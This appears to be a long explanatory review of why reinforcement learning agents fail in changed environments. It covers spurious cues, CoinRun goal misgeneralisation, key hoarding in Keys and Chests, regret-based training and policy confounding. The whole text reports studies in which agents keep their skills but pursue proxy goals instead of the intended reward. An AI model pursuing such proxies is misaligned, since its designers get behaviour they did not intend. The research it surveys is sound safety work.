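# Why reinforcement learning agents fail in changed environments, and whether identifying task-relevant states helps

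## What it means for a trained agent to fail in a changed environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers use it to train programs that play games or control robots, and to train language models to carry out tasks step by step. An agent can perform almost perfectly in the environment where it learned and then fail in one that a person would consider the same apart from superficial changes in appearance. Often the reason is that some cue, such as a colour or a position, happened to coincide with reward during training, and the agent came to depend on that cue instead of on what the task required. Some researchers try to address this by identifying what matters for the task and making the agent attend to it. They have tested such methods in mazes, video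 games, simulated robots and language-model agents.

### How an agent learns

Training consists of many episodes, each a run of the task from start to finish. At every step the environment is in some state, a full description of the situation, including where the walls are, where the agent stands, and whether it holds the key. The agent receives an observation, which may be the whole state but is often only part of it or an image of it, such as the pixels on a screen. The agent then takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that in many tasks is zero until the end.

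The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state if it follows its current policy. Many methods train an actor network and a critic network together. The actor holds the policy, and the critic estimates the value, which is used as a standard for judging the actor's choices.

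*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then updates the policy several times on that batch. Because unrestrained updates on the same data can make the policy much worse, PPO clips the training objective so that moving an action's probability more than, say, 20 per cent away from its old value does not improve the objective further.

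This procedure doesn't take into account why a policy succeeds. If one policy navigates by a door's position and another by its colour, and both get the same return in training, the procedure provides no basis for choosing the first over the second.

### Training contexts and test contexts

A changed environment is defined relative to a family of environments. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a family using a context *c*, which is whatever stays fixed within an episode but can differ between episodes, such as the layout, the colours, the friction of the floor or the position of the goal. Each value of *c* specifies one environment. In Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels are generated by a program, the context is the level's seed number. The standard test trains an agent on 200 levels and then scores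 it on the full range.

Let the training contexts come from a distribution $p_{\text{train}}$ and the test contexts from $p_{\text{test}}$, and let $R(\pi, c)$ be the expected return of policy π in context *c*. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}[R(\pi, c)] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}[R(\pi, c)]$$

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. If it solves 95 of 100 training mazes and 40 of 100 test mazes, the gap in average reward is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

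An agent that moves at random and solves 10 mazes in each set has a gap of zero despite performing badly, so Kirk and colleagues advise reading the gap alongside the test score, never in its place. The test mazes may also be harder than the training mazes. One way to check is to train a fresh agent directly on the test mazes. If that agent solves 60 in 100, harder mazes account for 0.35 of the gap and failure to transfer accounts for 0.20. A low test score also does not show how the agent failed. The agent may have stopped acting competently, which is a capability failure, or it may have kept its skills but pursued something other than what it was rewarded for, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

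Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, distinguishes two kinds of generalisation that are often conflated. Within-distribution generalisation means performing well on new cases from the same source as the training data, as in the Procgen test, where the 200 training levels are a random sample of the full range. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means performing well on cases from a different source, such as a maze with a grey door when the agent has seen only red, green and blue ones. Most of the failures discussed here are of the OOD kind, which is harder, and training on more levels from the original source won't necessarily fix them.

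Tests also differ in how much training they allow in the new environment. A zero-shot test allows none, although a policy with memory may still adjust within a single episode. A few-shot test allows a small amount. This choice can turn a failure into a success. *ASPECT* (2026), which proposes a method of transfer through language descriptions, reports that a PPO agent trained with a blue box as its target scored 2.80 when the target became a yellow toy duck, and 8.00 after 20,000 more training steps. Such a quick recovery is evidence of useful earlier learning only if an agent trained from scratch would have needed longer.

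Weak zero-shot transfer occurs in agents that learn a predictive model of their environment as well as in those that go straight from observation to action. *Before We Adapt* (2026) cites earlier work that found it in Dreamer, which learns such a model.

### What can change

A change can affect the environment's appearance (new colours, lighting or backgrounds), its layout (new walls or roads), its dynamics or rules (the same action now has a different effect), the goal, or the whole task at once. An agent can perform well under one kind of change and fail under another, and the difference in performance is sometimes extreme.

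*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) compiles published benchmark results, with training figures estimated from published learning curves. VRL3, a method for training simulated robot hands from images, succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in training. Its success rate fell to 0 when the scene had new colours, and to 61 per cent when the colours stayed the same but the camera was moved slightly. In a driving simulator, a method called SVEA had a return of about 90 in training and 98 under mildly altered weather, but 3.3 on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels.

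Fewer papers study changes to the rules, but the same compilation includes a simple case. A PPO agent trained without noise to control a simulated running figure earned a return of 5,751 when tested without noise and 3,790 when random noise disturbed its actions. Noise of the same nominal size in its observations cut the return to 901. Equal noise levels are not equally severe changes, so the comparison is only weak evidence of which kind of change is worse in general.

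Some changes belong to two categories at once. Replacing one robot arm with another alters both how the arm looks and how it moves, and all seven methods tested on such a swap lost between 75 and 84 per cent of their return. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that researchers who claim a method is robust should name the type of change they tested it under, since no method performed best under every type of change.

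If the goal changes and nothing in the observation indicates the new one, no single policy can be right both before and after the change, so failing such a test does not show a flaw in the agent. This may be why benchmarks vary the goal less often than the starting state or the appearance. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the starting state, which includes layout, 29 varied the appearance, 20 varied the reward, and 19 varied the dynamics. There is therefore less evidence about how agents handle new goals and new dynamics.

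The largest kind of change replaces the whole environment. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained language-model agents in one environment, such as a simulated web shop, and tested them in others that required different background knowledge and had different observations and actions. The agents did much worse in the unseen environments than in their training environments.

### Cues that mislead: the key-and-door maze

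An observation usually contains more information than the task needs. A feature is relevant if the right action depends on it. An irrelevant feature has no bearing on the task and does not predict reward, like the make of other cars on the road for a self-driving car. A spurious feature predicts reward or the right action in training but may not do so elsewhere. For example, a robot may learn to turn left at a certain poster because an obstacle always stood beside it in training. Such a correlation can come from the design of the training environment or from the agent's own habitual behaviour. Researchers call the second case policy confounding.

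Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a small maze to study such a cue. A wall with a locked door separates the agent from the goal, so the agent must pick up a key and unlock the door. The door stands at the north end, the centre or the south end of the wall. In training, the colour of the key and door indicated the door's position, with red for north, green for centre and blue for south. In the test, both were always grey. Colour never affected how the maze worked, but an agent could solve every training maze by memorising one route per colour.

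The experimenters trained agents with PPO and varied what each could see. One agent received the unfiltered image. Another saw added false doors, all of one colour, so only colour revealed where the real door was. A third saw the key and door recoloured grey from the start. A fourth got both changes, so it had almost no useful cues.

They measured regret, the shortfall from the best attainable return, scaled to be at most 1. Each agent had an encoder, which turns the image into a short list of numbers (the representation), and a decision part, which picks an action from those numbers. To find out which part caused the regret, they froze the encoder after training and retrained only the decision part in the grey mazes. Decision regret is the portion that this retraining removed, and recognition regret is the portion that remained because the encoder no longer supplied the necessary information.

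| What the agent saw | Regret in training | Regret in grey mazes | Recognition share | Decision share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered image | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| True door hidden among false ones | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Colours hidden | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Door and colours both hidden | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.256 | 0.023 |

Only the agent with the colours hidden solved the grey mazes without loss of performance. The unfiltered agent failed almost completely, mostly because of its decision part. Its encoder still registered where the door was, but it also registered the colour, and the decision part treated a grey maze as an unfamiliar place. Hüyük and colleagues call such a representation over-specific, because it keeps too much. The agent whose door was hidden had an under-specific representation. Its encoder had kept little besides the colour, so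 in a grey maze no decision part could do well with what was left. How much of the unfiltered agent's failure came from each part varied a good deal over the five training runs, so the split shows a tendency rather than a precise measurement.

The agent in the last row could make out neither the colours nor the true door, yet it did much better in the grey mazes than the agent that could see everything. Its regret was the same in training and test, so it had no meaningful generalisation gap, but its performance was mediocre in both.

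Making an over-specific representation smaller does not ensure that it keeps the right information. Hüyük and colleagues tried this on the unfiltered agent, cutting the encoder's output from 64 channels to smaller sizes. Decision regret fell as intended. But the smaller encoder kept the colour, which was as useful as the door in training, and dropped the door. Recognition regret rose, and the total did not improve. This fits the more general account in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) that a representation with too much information slows learning, while one with too little rules out the best policy.

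The third agent's perfect score was close to guaranteed. The experimenters knew that colour was the misleading cue and removed it by hand, and the recolouring made the training and test mazes look identical to the agent. The result shows that removing the misleading cue is enough, but it does not show how to identify that cue without knowing it in advance.

A second experiment, with the video game Pong, shows that an agent can pass one test of robustness and fail another. The screen included a bar that counted the frames and an extra picture computed from the positions of the ball and paddles. An agent that saw only the counter learned the game by rote. Its regret was 0.023 when the extra picture had a new style, but 0.954 when the ball started from a new position. An agent that saw the game and the extra picture, but not the counter, had a regret of 0.642 with the new picture style and 0.001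 with the new starting position.

### Three meanings of "task-relevant"

Proposals to identify "task-relevant states" do not all mean the same thing by it, and the maze is simple enough to show the differences.

Some methods try to identify the relevant features within an observation. In the maze, the door's position is relevant and its colour is not. These methods mask parts of the image or train the network to use only some regions.

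Others look for abstract states, which are groups of states treated as one because they require the same behaviour. All mazes with a north door would form one group, whatever their colour, and a policy learned for any member would work for the rest. The agent with hidden colours learned this grouping, as its representations did not distinguish between mazes with the door in the same place.

Most steps in an episode have little effect on the outcome, so a third approach is to identify the few that decide it, called critical states or critical steps. In the maze, these are picking up the key and unlocking the door. An agent that could recognise "I now have the key" in any maze could use what it learned about that state in a new layout, even if no image from training recurs.

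The cases that follow test all three ideas. Success with one is not evidence for the others. For example, an agent may attend to the right pixels and still fail to identify which moment matters for the task.

Once a method has identified something as relevant, it must get the agent to act on the information. It can change what the agent sees, as the filters in the maze did, or how the network represents it. It can also pay the agent. An intrinsic reward is a reward that the training method adds to the one the environment gives:

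$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{int}}$$

Here β sets the size of the bonus. A maze agent might get a small bonus for picking up the key, long before it reaches the goal. The test still counts only the environment's own reward, so the bonus helps only if it teaches behaviour that is useful in the new environment, which depends on what triggers the bonus. A bonus for touching the key, whatever it looks like, would teach behaviour that still works when the key turns grey. If the method had instead learned from the training mazes to treat red things as valuable, the same bonus would make the agent rely more on the misleading cue.

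## CoinRun: agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong target

CoinRun is a platform game that OpenAI researchers built to measure how well agents handle unseen levels. A program generates each level, placing the agent at the far left, a single coin at the far right, and obstacles in between that end the episode on contact. Only the coin gives a reward. For some years, the main lesson from the game was that agents need a great many training levels. Later experiments showed that an agent can master thousands of levels and still not go after the coin.

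### More levels narrow the gap

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so only the variety of levels differed. With the stronger of their two main network designs, the success rates were:

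| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99.2 per cent of training mazes but only 87.5 per cent of unseen ones, and the gap did not close until about 128,000 levels.

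The Procgen suite extended this work to 16 games, including CoinRun. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents strongly overfit small training sets in almost all of the games and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In another experiment, they trained agents on the same levels in the same order in every episode, roughly as older Atari benchmarks do. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

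*Stack more levels* (2026) finds the same trend in Mario levels, with an exception. An agent with a running style of play won 9.1 per cent of unseen levels after training on 100 levels and 64.8 per cent after training on 50,000. An agent that fought enemies reached 82.3 per cent with 10,000 levels but fell to 68.0 per cent with 50,000. Total training time was the same for every set of levels, so an agent with 50,000 levels had less practice on each, which may explain the drop.

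All these tests measure within-distribution generalisation. CoinRun's level generator puts the coin at the far right in both training and test levels, so a 98 per cent success rate on unseen levels is equally consistent with an agent that looks for the coin and one that runs right and avoids obstacles.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish these two agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels, many times the number that had closed the gap in the earlier CoinRun experiment, with the coin in its usual place. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

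The raw success rate understates this failure, because an agent running right hits many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the trained agent. The difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and made the coin invisible, their agent's reward hardly changed. In Langosco and colleagues' own comparison, however, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it. Seeing the coin may have had some influence, but not much.

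Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues randomised the coin's position in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and more randomisation reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. These changes worked because, in some levels, running right was no longer the same as reaching the coin. Adding more levels of the original kind would not have had this effect.

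### The actor and the critic learn different targets

Langosco and colleagues tested the agent's actor and critic separately. They gave the critic 950 images from different points in levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

To test the actor, the researchers changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had always been in training. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and went through it every time. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the end wall. A method that used this critic's estimates to find important states would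 therefore have picked out the wall.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined a CoinRun agent's internal state and found evidence that it did not represent the coin at all. If so, retraining only the part that chooses actions would help little, as with the door-maze agent whose encoder had discarded information about the door.

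### Defining the two kinds of failure

An agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun shows goal misgeneralisation, because it keeps its skills but pursues the wrong target. Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe the penalties. Competence can make a failure worse, since a stuck agent usually scores about zero and this one scored far below zero.

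The definition of goal misgeneralisation that Armstrong and colleagues use is easy to put in symbols. Let *g* be the intended goal, *g′* another goal, and $\pi_g$ a policy that is best for *g*. An agent with policy π shows goal misgeneralisation if, for some *g′*,

$$\text{in training: } \pi \approx \pi_{g'} \approx \pi_g \qquad\qquad \text{in the test: } \pi \approx \pi_{g'} \not\approx \pi_g$$

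For the CoinRun agent, *g* is reaching the coin and *g′* is reaching the right-hand end.

This leaves open how to decide that behaviour is directed at any goal, since even aimless twitching is optimal for some contrived reward. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did in an episode. One treats it as an agent with a goal. The other treats it as a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions:

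$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{g} p(\tau \mid g)\,\eta(g) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η gives the prior weight of each possible goal *g* or device *d*. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

The researchers tested this on a small grid. One set of trajectories went straight to where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced them. Another set wandered at random until it came across a memorised path, and the probability was 0.07. But the researchers had scripted these trajectories to imitate the two failures, so the result shows only that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun the diagnosis relies on observed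 behaviour and on experiments like the permeable wall.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new environment, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task. They count CoinRun as a case of goal misgeneralisation. But if the agent has no internal representation of the coin, it is less obvious that a little tuning would be enough.

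### Why reward cannot separate goals that coincide

Let $R_g(\pi, c)$ be the expected return of policy π in context *c* when the reward is for goal *g*. When the coin is always at the right-hand end,

$$R_g(\pi, c) = R_{g'}(\pi, c) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every training context } c$$

During training, the only information about the goal comes from the agent's rewards, and these are the same whichever goal the designers had in mind, so longer training or a better optimiser cannot help. Langosco and colleagues point to a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program is used to infer someone's goal from their behaviour, but several goals often explain that behaviour equally well.

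What the agent learns then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to reach some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one during training, when the proxy is easier to learn or brings reward more often than the intended goal. Moving right seems easier to learn than recognising a coin and steering towards it.

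In a maze experiment, an agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. Weakening a correlation slightly is therefore not always enough to stop an agent from relying on it, although in CoinRun, randomising the coin's position in just 2 per cent of levels helped a lot.

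In another maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not use position as a cue. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, a count that excludes cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Whether this is an error depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to pursue the colour or the shape, which it could not have learned from training.

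In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually guided agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colours, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all, most of them new to it. These results don't contradict those of Langosco and colleagues, whose maze used different objects and training, but they do show that agents don't generally prefer colour and that one maze is a poor basis for predicting which feature they will follow.

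The agents' choices were also predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often. They were right for 89.7 per cent of the pairs they had not used to set the scores. Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second. If both goals were red, for instance, the agent's preference for red grew stronger and it learned less about the new shape. Two agents with the same final training task can therefore choose different objects in a new maze.

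### Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, the proxy was a necessary step towards the reward, unlike the superficial cues in the earlier examples. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up a key by walking over it, and opens a chest by walking over it while holding a key, which uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Keys were scarce and each one could open a chest for a reward, so looking for keys and opening chests along the way was close to the best strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the inventory display, which showed pictures of its keys in the corner of the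 screen.

Hoarding keys earns no extra reward and delays opening the chests, so it lowers the discounted return slightly. With the discount factor of 0.999 in these experiments, a 50-step detour before opening a chest reduces that chest's discounted value by about 5 per cent. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because they are less sparse than the reward. The agent must pick up a key before it can open any chest, so keys provide an earlier and more frequent sign of progress.

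The agent correctly learned in training that picking up a key is a critical step, since no chest opens without one. But in the test mazes it continued to value keys when it already had enough. This is a problem for any method that gives a bonus for critical steps, such as ConSpec. A fixed bonus for every key would speed up learning in the training mazes but could strengthen the hoarding in the test mazes. To transfer well, the bonus would have to depend on whether the key is still needed to open a chest.

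Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern with shields. Their agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and a shield destroyed the monster on contact. Monsters were almost always present in training episodes of 25 steps. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed them all and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the period after the last monster was destroyed, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The short episodes contained the information that shields earn nothing by themselves, but the agent could do well in those episodes without using it.

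### Getting the missing information from elsewhere

The reward in ordinary CoinRun levels doesn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the right-hand end, so a remedy needs more information. Armstrong and colleagues added unlabelled experience from levels with displaced coins and one answer from a person. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), first learns from the training levels which situations brought a reward. It then explores 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and constructs two hypotheses about what the reward was for. In CoinRun these matched "reach the right-hand end" and "reach the coin". A person looks at an image typical of each and picks the right one. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. A "prudent" version doesn't ask a person and instead uses the average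 of the two hypotheses as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Rightward baseline | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human answer | 71.70% |

ACE also turned back for coins that the standard agent had run past, which is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages are. But the agent had explored and practised on levels of the new kind, so this was not a zero-shot test. It still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels, and without a figure for an agent trained with the true reward on such levels, it is hard to say how much room for improvement remained. The algorithm is proprietary and the experiment covers only one game, so the hope that ACE "could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation" is premature.

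Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. This would be expected if the internal state contains no information about the coin, since it would then look normal even when the coin is in an unusual place.

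A readable policy might reveal the problem before deployment. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree as the policy for a gridworld where the goal was always in the top right corner. Each branch tests whether a certain object is at a certain place in the agent's 3-by-3 view, so a person can check whether the policy looks for the goal or follows a fixed route. The tree is small because the grid is small, and a policy that works from the pixels of a game like CoinRun is much harder to read.

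### Choosing levels by regret

If some training levels separate the two goals, the agent could practise on them more. This approach identifies informative levels rather than features or steps within a level. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal can do badly on the true goal in that level. An example is a maze with the cheese away from the usual corner. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training.

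When α is small, failing on the distinguishing levels barely lowers the average return in training. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 0.01 and training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average return, training could produce this policy. The policy could then fail every level of a test made up entirely of distinguishing levels. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is.

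Minimax regret replaces the average with the worst case. The aim is to find the policy whose largest regret in any level is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{c} \left[ \max_{\pi'} R_g(\pi', c) - R_g(\pi, c) \right]$$

During training, an adversary looks for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent practises on them. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so its worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε in any level, however rare, and therefore at most ε on average in any test built from those levels.

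Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid-based games: a maze with cheese in a corner, a maze with cheese on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. Standard training, which drew levels at random with a fixed α, produced goal misgeneralisation in the corner maze and Keys and Chests until α reached about 10 per cent. In the dish maze, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent it. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

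The regret-based methods stored high-regret levels for the agent to replay. One of them, ACCEL, also slightly edited stored levels to create similar ones. In the corner maze, all of these methods trained the agent to reach the cheese at α = 1 per cent. With an exact measure of regret, ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Computing regret exactly required a program that solved each level, which is rarely available outside small games. The practical substitute is the best return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average. In Keys and Chests, this estimate made ACCEL perform worse than random selection. The agent seldom achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low in the levels it needed for training. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found more generally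 that the practical approximations used by existing methods of this kind do not correlate with true regret.

The approach also needs a way to find or create distinguishing levels. When α is zero, replaying levels cannot help, although ACCEL still succeeded when its edits could move the cheese. Designers don't have to know the proxy in advance, which is an advantage over removing a misleading cue by hand. But the reward must be correct in the rare levels, where designers are perhaps least likely to have checked it.

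Partial observation also weakens the guarantee. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but require different turns. No policy can be right in both, so some regret always remains. The adversary then keeps selecting these two mazes even after the agent has learned all it can from them, and the agent gets too little practice on mazes it could still learn to solve.

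## The Frozen T-Maze: how an agent's own habits create misleading cues

In CoinRun, the level design created the misleading correlation, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. An agent can also create one through its own behavior. Once it settles on a route, it sees little else, and cues that are unreliable elsewhere in the environment begin to predict reward. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and works out when it occurs.

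### A signal the agent stops using

The main example is a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. At the starting cell the agent sees a signal, either green or purple. It then heads right, towards a green goal and a purple goal. The goal that matches the signal gives a reward of +1 and the other gives −1. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so the agent should take a shortest path. It always observes its location but sees the signal only at the start. It remembers past observations, so it could use the signal at any point.

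Suppose the agent learns to go up immediately after a green signal and down immediately after a purple one. The two paths never overlap, so its location shows which signal it saw. It can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time.

The test maze has a patch of ice in the middle, which makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that remembers the signal can still go to the right goal. One that relies on its location will walk efficiently to the wrong goal and receive a reward of −1 instead of +1. This looks more like goal misgeneralisation than a capability failure.

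Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents in a maze without ice and periodically tested them in one with ice. Returns rose in both mazes at first. Further training then lowered the return on ice as the agents committed to particular paths. They report this drop as learning curves averaged over 10 runs, not as a single number.

To examine what the agents had learned, the researchers gave the policy network the same history twice, changing only the colour of the remembered signal, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced the agent's actions in the top right cell. By 100,000 steps, it had no influence there but more at the starting cell. The agent was using the signal to choose a path and then ignoring it. The drop on ice alone would be weaker evidence, since an agent might also fail because it had never slipped before.

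### Why the best policy needs less information than the task

In the paper's framework, a set of variables describes each state. In the maze these are the locations, signals and actions so far. A state representation Φ keeps some of the variables and ignores the rest. It is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and the next representation, for every state and action:

$$R(s,a)=R_{\Phi}(\Phi(s),a)$$

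$$\sum_{s' :\, \Phi(s')=z} T(s' \mid s,a)=P_{\Phi}(z \mid \Phi(s),a) \quad \text{for every } z$$

Here *T* gives the probability of each next state *s′*, and *z* is a value the representation could take at the next step. $R_{\Phi}$ and $P_{\Phi}$ are the reward and the probability of *z* predicted from the representation alone. The condition is analogous to bisimulation, a criterion for treating two states as equivalent. A Markov representation is minimal if dropping any of its variables would break the condition. In the maze, the minimal representation is the initial signal and the current location.

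A π-Markov representation has to meet the same condition only in the states that policy π visits, and only for the actions π takes there. Let $\bar F^{*}$ be the variables in a minimal representation. Proposition 1 of the paper states that for every policy π there is a π-Markov representation whose variables $\bar F^{\pi}$ satisfy

$$\bar F^{\pi} \subseteq \bar F^{*} \quad \text{in every state that } \pi \text{ visits,}$$

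and that in some cases $\bar F^{\pi}$ is strictly smaller. The first part holds because information that is sufficient everywhere is also sufficient in the states the policy visits. An agent that never moves is an extreme example of the second part. It gets the same reward at every step, so it needs no variables at all.

In the maze, even an optimal policy can require less information than the full task. If the agent moves at random, it may reach the green goal after either signal, so predicting the reward requires both the signal and the location. The optimal policy takes a separate path for each signal and reaches the green goal only after a green signal, so location alone is enough from the second step onwards.

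Other shortest paths overlap, and an agent that used them would have to remember the signal for longer. These paths earn just as much in training, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer them.

Habits can also make an agent depend on variables that the task never requires. If an agent always starts in the same cell and follows the same route, the number of steps taken determines its position, so it can choose its actions by step count. The Pong agent in Hüyük and colleagues' experiment did something similar when it learned by rote from a frame counter.

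### The policy as a confounder

A confounder influences two variables and can make them correlate even if neither causes the other. Suau and colleagues use causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects, to show how a policy acts as a confounder. When the agent moves at random, its actions determine its location, and the signal and location together determine the final reward. No arrow runs from the signal to the actions, so location carries no information about the signal.

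The optimal policy adds an arrow from the signal to the first action. That action determines the later locations, so the signal and location become correlated. In the general version of the diagram, the policy influences both current and next variables, so it can change how they relate.

To separate cause from correlation, the paper uses the do-operator, which stands for setting a variable by intervention. If the agent is at the green goal at step 8,

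$$R^{\pi^*}(L_8=\text{green goal})=+1 \qquad\qquad R^{\pi^*}(\text{do}(L_8=\text{green goal}))=\pm 1$$

The left side describes an agent that reached its position by its usual path, so the signal must have been green. On the right side, the agent is put in that position regardless of the signal, as the ice might do. A policy confounds a representation when the two sides differ, either in the reward or in the prediction of the next representation.

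By Theorem 1, any π-Markov representation with fewer variables than the minimal Markov representation is confounded. The proof is by contradiction. If such a representation were not confounded, its predictions would hold in every state, including those the policy never visits. It would then be a Markov representation with fewer variables than the minimal one, which is impossible.

Suau and colleagues use the term out-of-trajectory generalisation for performing well on unfamiliar routes through a familiar environment, and treat it as a special case of OOD generalisation. They give the example of an office robot that takes a corridor to fetch coffee and goes to the printer room to fetch copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee, but comes back with copies instead. It could have taken that route during training, whereas a wet floor would be a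 new kind of environment.

### What habitual behaviour hides

The paper has two other test environments. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key near the left end of a corridor and opens a door at the right end. It doesn't observe whether it has the key, so it has to remember where it has been. In training it always starts at the left, so it has the key whenever it gets near the door. In the test it starts near the door without the key.

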